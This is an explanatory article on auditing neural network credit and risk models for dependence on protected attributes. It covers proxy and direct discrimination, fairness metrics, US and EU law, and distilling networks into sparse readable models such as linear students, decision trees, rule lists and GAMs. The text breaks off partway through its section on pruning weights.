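# Using sparse, readable models of large neural networks to audit dependence on protected attributes

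## What does it mean for a model to depend on a protected attribute?

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to score people, for example on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a defendant is to offend again. Some of these models are neural networks, which turn inputs about a person (income, postcode, years in the current job) into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit past cases.

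An auditor checking a large neural network for discrimination wants to know whether its predictions depend on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or policy restricts as a basis for treating people differently. One approach is to extract from the network a much smaller model that a person can read, and to look there for the variables that matter. People use "depend" to mean that a model uses the attribute directly, that it uses other inputs that stand in for the attribute, or that its outputs differ in any way between groups. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, so what the auditor should look for varies with the definition.

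The network's weights are little help in working out how strongly it uses a variable. Large networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. A modest network with 50 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units each and a single output has 50 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,051,000 weights, and a lender might train it on a few tens of thousands of past loans. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that in a linear regression, the coefficient on a variable indicates how strongly the model uses it. In the network, a million separate routes lead from postcode to the output, and because the units respond non-linearly, the effect of postcode can differ from one applicant to the next. The weights also have no fixed meanings, since swapping two units in a layer together with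 their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same.

A model's dependence on a protected attribute is determined by the population as well as the weights. For example, whether postcode stands in for race depends on who lives where. So an auditor also always needs audit data, which is a set of cases, with the network's outputs for them, used to fit and test the small model.

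A model can still depend on race when race is left out of its inputs, because it can use a proxy, which is an input that is correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the classic example of redlining, in which lenders explicitly excluded race from their decisions but used zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness" because the other inputs are often enough to predict the missing attribute. The link may appear only when several inputs are combined, which large networks do well. A person who checks inputs one at a time will miss it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, therefore suggest that it may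 be better to include the attribute in training and then measure how much the predictions depend on it.

### Direct use, proxies and group differences

Direct dependence means that the output changes when someone changes the protected attribute as an input and holds all else fixed. If *f* is the model, *x* the other inputs and *a* the attribute, coded 0 or 1, then the direct dependence for a given person is

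$$f(x, 1) - f(x, 0).$$

Direct dependence on a protected attribute is easy to test, since the auditor only has to alter one input and run the network again. A common version of the test, which Adler and colleagues describe, replaces the attribute with random noise and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. But if the network never receives the attribute, its accuracy doesn't fall at all, so a lender that redlines by using neighborhood as a proxy for race would pass.

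Dependence through proxies is harder to establish. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates whether a variable could serve as a proxy from whether a model used it as one. Weerts and colleagues build their legal framework on that distinction and call the two elements proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recover the protected attribute from the variable. Photographs of faces have high proxy capacity, because modern algorithms can probably predict skin colour from them, but a face recognition system trained on them need not use that information to disadvantage any racial group. Adler and colleagues apply a strict standard of capacity in their audits. They count an attribute as removed only when no classifier can predict it from the remaining data, and they judge the classifier by its balanced error rate, which is the average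 of its error rates in each group. With two groups, random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether "use" includes an attribute's indirect effects. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that gives a high weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Changing only the degree subject barely changes the score. But computer science students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied computer science instead of another subject would also have more experience. A causal definition from Kilbertus and colleagues counts this indirect effect, so under that definition the model could discriminate through degree subject.

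Prince and Schwarcz narrow the term differently. They count an input as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute itself affects the outcome. Suppose that women drive more safely than men and that a car insurer, unable to measure careful driving directly, relies on part-time work, which is more common among women. This is proxy discrimination in their sense. Their definition excludes a hiring algorithm that uses an applicant's vocabulary as a sign of education, even if better educated people are less often religious and the algorithm therefore disadvantages believers. Definitions like these may fit moral intuition better than plain correlation does, but they require the auditor to assume what causes what, which audit data alone rarely settle. In contrast, the auditor can directly measure correlation and the model's use of an input.

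Statistical dependence is the broadest of the three meanings. It exists when a model's outputs are distributed differently across groups, whichever inputs cause the difference. Tschantz calls this bottom-line impact.

The different meanings of dependence can give different answers about the same model, as this example shows. A lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups, group 0 and group 1, and sorts postcodes into type A and type B. Its model approves everyone in type A and refuses everyone else. 80% of group 1 applicants and 40% of group 0 applicants live in type A postcodes.

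| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| In postcode type A (approved) | 400 | 200 |
| In postcode type B (refused) | 100 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |

The gap is 40 percentage points even though group is not an input. Direct dependence is zero, because changing an applicant's group would not change the decision. Postcode has considerable proxy capacity. Guessing "group 1" for type A postcodes and "group 0" for type B gives the correct group for 700 of the 1,000 applicants, a balanced error rate of 30%. Postcode is also the model's only input, so every decision is based on it.

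Suppose a second lender ignores postcode, looks at group, and approves 400 members of group 1 and 200 members of group 0 by lottery. The approval rates are the same as before, but the dependence is now entirely direct. A third lender approves everyone in type A, plus 200 of the 300 members of group 0 in type B. Each group receives 400 approvals, which closes the gap, but this lender refuses every member of group 1 in type B while approving most members of group 0 there. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would flag the first two lenders equally and clear the third.

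If a score is linear, the direct and proxy routes add up neatly. For a score αA + βP, where *A* is group and *P* is the proxy, the difference between the group averages is

$$\alpha + \beta\,\big(E[P \mid A=1] - E[P \mid A=0]\big).$$

The first term is the direct part, and the second is the part that runs through the proxy. For the first lender, α is 0, β is 1 and the bracket is 0.8 − 0.4. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) derives how each coefficient changes when a modeller forces the group averages to match, and shows that bias can persist or shift through correlated variables. In a neural network, the gap doesn't split into such a simple sum, because the effect of one input varies with the others.

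### Measuring the gap between groups

The usual measures of group fairness put a number on statistical dependence. In what follows, Ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction, *Y* = 1 is a good real outcome such as repaying a loan, and *A* is group. The demographic parity difference is the gap in the rate of favourable predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0).$$

For the first lender, the difference between the rates is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Some researchers instead use the ratio of the rates, here 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and treat a value of 0.8 or less as a warning sign, following the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

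Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, object to parity as a standard of fairness for two reasons. First, a lender could meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Parity also doesn't ensure that a model ignores group membership. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, drawing on a result by Divol and Gaucher, that when a model cannot see the attribute, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity implicitly infers group membership from the other inputs.

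Hardt and colleagues propose comparing people whose real outcomes are the same. Equal opportunity holds when, among those who would repay, both groups have the same chance of approval, so that this gap is zero:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0).$$

Equalised odds is stricter and asks for the same equality among those who would default as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

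Whether the first lender's model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds depends on who would have repaid. Suppose 300 applicants in each group would repay, spread evenly across postcodes. The model approves 240 of the 300 in group 1 and 120 of the 300 in group 0, a gap of 40 points. The gap is also 40 points among those who would default (160 of 200 against 80 of 200). Suppose instead that everyone in type A would repay and nobody in type B would. The model makes the same decisions, and the demographic parity difference is still 40 points, but the model now makes no mistakes and satisfies both measures exactly. In practice a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so calculating these two measures often involves guessing what those applicants would have done.

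The measures also give different results on real data. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, trained a neural network on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. On cases held out from training, the rate at which it predicted an income above $50,000 differed by 16 percentage points between men and women. Among people who actually earned less than $50,000, the difference was 6 points.

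A fourth measure compares people who are alike in respects that an auditor accepts as legitimate reasons for a decision. If *Z* stands for those variables, the conditional gap at each value *z* is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z, A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z, A=0),$$

and an auditor can average it over the applicants. Everything turns on the choice of *Z*. If postcode counts as legitimate, the first lender's gap is zero, because within type A the model approves everyone and within type B nobody. If only income counts, and income is unrelated to postcode within each group, the full 40 points remain. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes the general point that the formula cannot justify its own conditioning variables. Law or knowledge of the field has to supply them, and a variable that seems neutral may itself carry the mark of past unfairness. An auditor who lets the lender choose *Z* has more or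 less let the lender choose the result.

In a paper included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Mougan, State and colleagues argue that equal outcomes differ from equal treatment and that demographic parity captures only equal outcomes. Hardt and colleagues reach a related conclusion about their own criteria. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds use only predictions, groups and real outcomes, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test limited to these can always distinguish situations that people would judge quite differently. For example, the lender that uses postcode and the lender that runs a lottery by group score the same on all three measures if good payers are spread evenly across postcodes. To learn which inputs account for a gap, someone has to look inside the model or experiment with its inputs.

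### The legal distinction

Direct dependence is closest to disparate treatment in US law and direct discrimination in EU law, which involve treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Statistical dependence is closest to disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU, where a neutral-looking practice puts a group at a disadvantage that the user of the practice cannot justify. Using a proxy can fall into either category. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU direct discrimination requires no intent and covers any criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was sex discrimination. In US credit law, by contrast, a neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it functions as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of advantaging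 or disadvantaging people by protected characteristics. This limit comes from *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published on 22 April with effect 90 days later. The rule drops the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. It still bars credit scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, so a US lender could not deploy a scoring model trained with race as an input, even though such a model might be useful for testing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced its opinion that the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, and in August the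 Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The statutes themselves have not changed. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under federal employment and housing law, and the June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). As of December 2026, a gap between groups therefore exposes a US company to much less federal enforcement than a year earlier, but the company can still be sued.

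### What makes a model sparse

Measures of outputs cannot locate the source of a gap, so auditors turn to models they can read. A sparse model has few active parts, and it matters whether those parts are inputs, weights or internal features.

A scorecard that uses five of the 50 available inputs is sparse in inputs, so an auditor can check each of the five for proxy capacity. Sparsity in weights may not reduce the number of inputs to check. Deleting 95% of the 50,000 weights in the first layer of the network described earlier leaves 2,500, an average of 50 for each input, so all 50 inputs may still affect the prediction. Internal features are the patterns that a network computes between its inputs and its output, such as a combination of units that responds strongly to applicants who have moved house often. A network is sparse in these features if only a few are active for any one applicant,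 but each feature may still depend on every input, and a person still has to work out what each one represents.

The model in the postcode example has one input and one rule, which is about as sparse as a model can be. A reader can see from the rule that postcode alone determines every decision, but can find the 40-point gap only by applying the rule to applicants whose groups are known.

Auditors can get a sparse model by pruning, which means removing weights, units or inputs from the trained network, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In distillation, the teacher is the large model whose behaviour the auditor wants to understand. The student is the small model that imitates it. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, and for yes-or-no decisions Aïvodji and colleagues define it as the share of *n* cases on which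 the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{student}(x_i) = \text{teacher}(x_i)\big].$$

Fidelity is different from accuracy, which measures how well a model's outputs match the real world. Bastani and colleagues extracted a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, from a neural network that classified wines by origin. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the tree scored 0.913 for agreement with the network and 0.755 against the true origins, while the network itself scored 0.795 against the true origins. The first figure is the relevant one for an audit, because the extracted model should reproduce the network's mistakes, including any that fall mainly on one group.

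A student with high fidelity can still be wrong about the gap between groups. Suppose a student agrees with the first lender's model on 90% of the 1,000 applicants. If all 100 disagreements are members of group 1 whom the lender approved and the student refuses, group 1's approvals fall from 400 to 300, and the gap is 20 points in the student but 40 in the lender's model. With two groups of equal size, the student's demographic parity difference can be wrong by up to twice the rate of disagreement.

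## How is a small, readable model distilled from a large network?

An auditor can distil a network without seeing its weights or knowing how the developer trained it, as long as they can run it on cases. The work has six steps: choose the audit data, record the network's outputs, fit the small model to them, set the model's size, measure its fidelity on cases not used for fitting, and read the result. Decisions at every step affect which variables end up in the small model, and so what the auditor concludes about a protected attribute.

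Engineers often distil networks so that they need less computation to run, but this doesn't by itself make them readable. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that pruning and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, also make a black box smaller or faster without making it easier to interpret. For an audit, the student has to be a kind of model that people can read, such as a short weighted sum, a decision tree, a list of rules or a set of curves.

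### Choosing the cases

Real past applicants are the natural audit data, because a network's dependence on a protected attribute varies with who applies. Suppose a network subtracts 10 points from the scores of women who work part-time and otherwise ignores sex. The auditor fits a student with one coefficient for sex and one for part-time work. For this same network, the coefficient on being a woman is −5 if half the applicants of each sex work part-time, but −1 if only a tenth do, and a student built to be sparse may drop a coefficient that small.

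The number of real cases shrinks quickly as the data is split into subgroups. Four yes-or-no questions in a row, each splitting the data evenly, leave about 60 of 1,000 applicants in each branch. But a network can score any input, so an auditor can also make up cases and use the network to label them.

The simplest way to generate synthetic cases is to draw each input separately from its own distribution. This produces some impossible people, such as 19-year-olds with 30 years of work experience, so the student is fitted partly to scores that no real person would receive. It also removes the correlation between a proxy and the protected attribute. Of the 1,000 applicants to the lender that approves by postcode, 600 live in type A postcodes. If an auditor draws group and postcode separately, about 60% of each synthetic group lives in type A, and the 40-point gap in approvals disappears. Synthetic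 cases can help to fit a student, but the auditor should measure fidelity and group gaps on real cases.

Unrepresentative cases can also lead a student to match the teacher for the wrong reasons. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) describes image experiments with artificial correlations in the distillation data. Students trained with simple distillation methods did little better than chance on test data, while those trained with SubDistill, a more advanced method, kept their performance. The paper recommends aligning the student with the teacher's overall strategy as well as its predictions. An auditor who sees only the teacher's outputs can't do that directly and has to look for cases in which the suspect variables vary separately.

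### Recording the teacher's outputs

For each case, the auditor records either the network's score, such as an 80% chance of repayment, or only its decision, known as a hard label. Scores carry more information. Suppose a network gives two applicants who differ only in sex scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and the lender approves everyone above 0.50. Both applicants are labeled "approve", so a student fitted to labels can't learn the difference between them. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) note in *Residual-as-Teacher* that scores have generally worked better than labels as targets. However, some lenders will disclose only decisions, and an auditor who cares only about approvals may not mind missing score differences that never change a decision.

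*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fits students to logits when the teacher is a classifier. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, so a student that adds up contributions never produces an impossible probability. Fitting to logits also puts a lot of weight on applicants about whom the network is nearly certain, few of whom are close to the cut-off for approval. This is because the logit scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.70 on that scale, while the step from 0.70 to 0.80 is only 0.54.

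### Fitting the student

The auditor then looks for the student *g* that best balances closeness to the teacher *f* against size:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(g).$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores over the *n* cases. The second is a penalty on the student's size, and λ sets how much fidelity the auditor will give up for a smaller student. Neither term uses real outcomes.

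The student's inputs can differ from the teacher's. An auditor can include race in the student even if the network never receives it, but the coefficient on race then depends on which other inputs the student has. For the lender that approves by postcode, a student given only group as an input has a coefficient of 0.4 on group, which is the whole gap in approval rates. If postcode is added as an input, it gets a coefficient of 1 and the coefficient on group falls to 0.

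### Sparse linear students

The simplest student is a weighted sum of the inputs. An auditor can make it sparse in inputs with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the training loss. Shrinking a coefficient by a given amount reduces the penalty equally however small the coefficient already is, so inputs that contribute little drop out completely.

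Take a teacher whose score is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃, with independent, standardised inputs, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor minimises half the mean squared difference plus 0.5 times the sum of the absolute coefficients. (Using the full mean squared difference with a penalty of 1 would give the same student.) Because the inputs are independent, the objective splits into a separate piece for each one:

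$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}(w_j-b_j)^2+0.5\,|b_j|\Big],\qquad w=(2,\ 1,\ 0.2),$$

where *w* holds the teacher's coefficients and *b* the student's. For positive *b*ⱼ, the slope of each piece is *b*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ + 0.5, which is zero when *b*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ − 0.5. If *w*ⱼ is less than 0.5, any positive coefficient costs more than it gains, and the best choice is zero. The student's coefficients are therefore 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

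The teacher's scores have variance 2² + 1² + 0.2² = 5.04. The student's coefficients are off by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves a variance of 0.54 unexplained, so the student explains 1 − 0.54/5.04, or about 89%. Most of this error arises because the penalty shrinks the two coefficients it keeps. The auditor can undo the shrinkage by refitting the two remaining inputs without the penalty, which restores their coefficients to 2 and 1. The unexplained variance then falls to 0.04, and the student explains about 99%.

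| Penalty | Coefficients on *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | Variance explained | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 89.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 59.5% | 79.4% |

Suppose that *x*₃ is sex, coded −1 and 1 in two groups of equal size. The refitted student looks almost perfect but omits sex, even though changing an applicant's sex moves the network's score by 0.4. If the other two inputs follow bell curves and the lender approves scores above zero, the network approves 53.6% of one group and 46.4% of the other, a gap of about 7 percentage points, while the student approves half of each group. A penalty below 0.2 would have kept sex in the student.

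A linear student's coefficients are easy to read, though less so when inputs are correlated. The student gives each input the same effect for everyone, so if it has separate terms for sex and part-time work, it cannot show that sex matters only for people who work part-time.

### Decision trees

A decision tree gives the same prediction to everyone whose answers to its questions lead to the same end point, or leaf. An auditor can see which variables affect the predictions and for whom. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms, such as CART and C4.5, choose the question that best separates the outcomes, then repeat the process within each branch. Each question divides the cases further, so the algorithms choose questions deep in the tree based on few cases.

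Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), dealt with this shortage of cases by querying the network while building the tree. Before choosing a question for a branch, their algorithm, Trepan, considers at least 1,000 cases, including new ones that it generates to meet all the conditions on the path to that branch and labels with the network. It draws each input's value separately, from that input's distribution in the training data. A question can combine conditions, for example whether at least two of three statements are true.

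Trepan expands branches in order of their potential to improve fidelity:

$$\text{priority} = \text{share of cases reaching the branch}\times(1-\text{fidelity within it}).$$

A branch with 30% of cases and 80% fidelity has priority 0.06, so it is split before a branch with 5% of cases and 50% fidelity, which has priority 0.025. Because Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 questions, a small group that the tree fits badly could go without further splits, which is a drawback if an auditor cares about that group.

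Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on networks with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease, 95.9% for congressional voting, and 85.7% and 92.4% for two DNA problems. They also predicted real outcomes better than trees that C4.5 learned from the original data. On heart disease, for example, Trepan's trees were right 81.8% of the time, C4.5's trees 71.0%, and the networks 84.5%. On the larger DNA problem, Trepan's trees used an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

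*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) generates more realistic synthetic cases by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the real data and drawing cases from it. Inputs are independent within a cluster, but inputs that rise together across clusters also rise together in the synthetic cases. For each branch, the algorithm draws new cases that satisfy the branch's conditions and labels them with the teacher. It then picks the question that most reduces Gini impurity, the chance that two random cases from the same branch have different labels. Each branch's impurity is weighted by the share of cases that reach it.

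Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of synthetic cases grows, the tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. With enough cases, sampling error therefore becomes negligible, but the limiting tree may still copy the network poorly if it has too few questions. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART's on all 12 test problems, often by a small margin. For trees distilled from neural networks, the fidelity scores (1 is perfect) were 0.956 against CART's 0.949 for breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 for skin disease and 0.842 against 0.820 for prostate cancer.

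More sampling also makes the trees more stable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk, using 2,000 synthetic cases per question, an average of 52% of the questions matched between any two trees. With 20,000 cases, 67% matched. An older method that discards unsuitable random cases, instead of generating suitable ones directly, reached only 25%. Even at 67%, a third of the questions differed between trees, so an auditor should extract several trees before drawing conclusions from an attribute that appears in one.

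In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted school grades on a 20-point scale with gender as an input. A random forest averages many large trees, but the extraction method works the same way on a network. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, always at the fourth or fifth level. The gap between the average predictions for male and female students averaged 0.49 points in those seven cases and 0.25 points in the other three, so the trees omitted gender when the gap was smaller but still present. Since the gap is a difference between group averages, some of it may have come through other inputs.

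The trees also showed where gender mattered. In five of the seven, the affected students were those with low grades in another class, which a single importance score for gender would not have revealed. *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robot control, found a related advantage of trees for individual decisions. On the same inputs, a tree typically reached a decision after three or four conditions, while a sparse linear model spread its evidence over many inputs.

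### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, score a list by its error rate plus a charge for each of its *K* rules:

$$R = \text{error} + \lambda K.$$

With λ = 0.01, the penalty for adding a rule equals the penalty for getting 1% of the cases wrong. Angelino and colleagues fit their rule lists to real outcomes, but an auditor can use the network's decisions as the labels instead. The error is then one minus fidelity.

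The CORELS algorithm finds the list with the lowest possible score and proves that no list built from the same candidate rules does better. It builds lists one rule at a time. The mistakes made by the rules already in a list, plus the penalty for those rules, set a minimum score for every longer list that begins the same way. If that minimum is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards all those longer lists at once. On datasets with thousands of cases, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. In an audit, this proof rules out a careless search as the reason a protected attribute is missing from the list.

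However, a rule can be missing because of λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a fraction λ of the cases. If λ is 0.01 and the auditor has 10,000 cases, an optimal list cannot include a rule that decides fewer than 100 of them, however badly the network treats those people.

One rule list predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no for everybody else. By following the rules in order, a reader can see that the prediction depends directly on sex only for people aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. For example, the list predicts yes for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences and no for a woman of the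 same age and record, but it predicts yes for both if they have four.

Reading a rule list takes some care, because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about extracted models. One question required them to recognize that only the first three lines of a rule list applied to certain patients, and 65% answered it correctly. For the equivalent question about a tree, 91% answered correctly, even though the tree was much larger.

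### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve:

$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p).$$

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, explain that a person can work out a GAM's prediction by reading one value off each curve and adding the values up. They also found that equally accurate GAMs can show different effects of race. The curve for age shows an auditor whether the network penalises the young, the old or both, whereas a linear student would have to fit a straight line through all ages. For a category such as race, the "curve" is one number for each group.

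Tan and colleagues tested whether such curves describe the teacher or only its training data. They generated 50,000 cases from a formula with eight relevant inputs and two irrelevant ones, then trained a large and a small network on them. The large network's typical error was 0.14 and the small one's was 0.48. The large network's GAM students had curves close to the true formula, with flat curves for the irrelevant inputs. The small network's students had cruder curves, as expected if the curves reflect what each teacher learned. In another test, the teacher was a network trained on medical measurements that experts had sorted into bands. The students received the raw measurements, and their curves still had steps at the edges of the bands.

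Tan and colleagues also used the method on a network trained on credit data from the scoring company FICO. FICO had named 16 inputs that should push predictions in one direction only, and the curves for 15 of them moved in the required direction. The curve for months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. When the researchers varied that input in the network itself, predictions rose for 70% of cases.

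A GAM cannot show effects that depend on a combination of inputs unless the auditor adds terms for them. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two types of postcode, with equal numbers of men and women in each. A network adds one point to men's scores in type A and subtracts one in type B, and does the reverse for women. Changing any applicant's sex changes the score by two points, but these effects cancel on average, so the GAM's value for sex is zero. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues added the product of two inputs to their formula, the curve for one input did not change because the other averaged zero.

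Adding a term for each pair of inputs would solve this problem, but 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs, too many to read. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large pretrained models to choose which combinations to include. An auditor can also include every pair that contains the protected attribute, which adds 49 terms when there are 50 inputs.

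### Setting the size and measuring fidelity

The auditor chooses the size of the student, which may be measured in coefficients, questions, rules or curves. A sensible procedure is to fit students of several sizes, compare their fidelity on cases not used for fitting, and pick the smallest one beyond which fidelity barely improves. The final fidelity figure should come from a third set of cases, because the chosen student's fidelity on the cases used to select it tends to be too high.

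Readable students of complicated teachers can be large and still make many errors, and larger students aren't always more faithful. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distilled a power-grid controller into a decision tree with 100 leaves and up to 18 questions in a row. The tree chose the same action as the controller in 78.3% of test situations, while a random forest with about 190,000 nodes did so in only 63.3%.

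The fidelity an audit needs depends on the size of the effect the auditor is looking for. In the school-grades example, the extracted trees had a mean squared difference from their teacher networks of 0.40, so they were typically off by about 0.63 points, which is more than the gender gap. An average over many pupils can still be accurate when individual predictions are not, but only if the trees don't tend to predict higher grades than the networks for one gender and lower grades for the other.

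Larger teachers are often harder to imitate. Using data from an online lender, Tan and colleagues distilled one network with two layers of 512 units and another with a single layer of eight. The best GAM student of the large network typically differed from it by 1.71 points, compared with 1.14 for the small network. The large network's predictions differed from the true loan scores by 1.91, so the student's error in copying the network was nearly as large as the network's error in predicting the scores.

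If no single small student matches the large network closely enough, an auditor can fit many local ones. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a separate linear model around each case of interest, using a black-box teacher as a guide. Each student can be nearly as accurate as the teacher on similar cases. But it describes only those cases, so an auditor who wants to know how a lender treats a whole group of applicants must fit and compare many students.

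### What students inherit from their teachers

A student that copies its teacher well also copies the teacher's errors. *PCoreSet* (2025) formalizes this for classifiers whose predictions cluster in a biased way. If training gives weight *w* to the true label and 1 − *w* to the teacher's output, the centre of each cluster moves to the same weighted average of the two. Suppose a network predicts an average repayment probability of 0.6 for a group of applicants who all repay. With equal weights, the student's average is about 0.8, and with pure imitation (*w* = 0) it stays at about 0.6. An auditor wants pure imitation because any weight on the true labels would partly hide the network's underestimate.

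People who plan to use the student for predictions want it to avoid the teacher's errors. Yamamoto and Wainwright designed a method called residual-as-teacher for this purpose. It requires some cases with known outcomes and a teacher that the researcher can retrain. In each round, the researcher measures the student's errors on those cases, trains the teacher to predict the errors, and uses its predictions to correct the student. As a simplified example, suppose a teacher captures only 80% of any pattern it is trained on. A student that copies it stays at 80%, however much data there is. With residual-as-teacher, the student captures 80% after one round, 96% after two and 99.2% after three, because each round recovers 80% of what is still missing.

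Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a similar separation for a family of regression methods. When the teacher is biased, direct copying leaves an error that does not shrink as the data grow, while the error of their method, residual-as-teacher, shrinks at the best possible rate. They also tested both methods on images from ten categories, using small networks as teachers. Direct copying did slightly better when the test images were lightly distorted, and residual-as-teacher did better as the distortion increased.

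This correction would be a mistake in an audit. If a network underestimates one group's chance of repaying, a student that copies it directly should too, but residual-as-teacher would tend to remove the error the auditor is looking for. An auditor who wants to separate the network's errors from patterns in real outcomes can instead fit one small model to the network's predictions and another to the outcomes, then compare the two, as in a method called Distill-and-Compare.

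Students can also pick up faults that their teachers don't have. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined teachers trained to avoid relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in general. Distillation did not pass this resistance on effectively, and it could leave students more susceptible to them. Students agreed with their teachers more when they were closer in size. These students were neural networks. A tree with 31 nodes is much further in size from a network with a million weights, so an auditor who finds that the tree uses race can't assume that the network does.

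## How is the network itself made sparse enough to read?

A distilled student is a separate model, and it can differ from its teacher in ways that are hard to find. Someone who has the network's weights can instead remove parts of the network itself. Few lenders publish their weights, so this is mostly an option for a lender's own staff or for a regulator that can demand the model.

### Pruning weights

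The simplest way to prune a network is to delete the weights closest to zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, also ranks this method among the most effective. For example, suppose a unit adds up four independent, standardised inputs with weights of 0.90, −0.40, 0.05 and −0.02. Deleting the last two weights hardly changes the sum, because they account for only about 0.3% of its variance (0.0029 of 0.9729).

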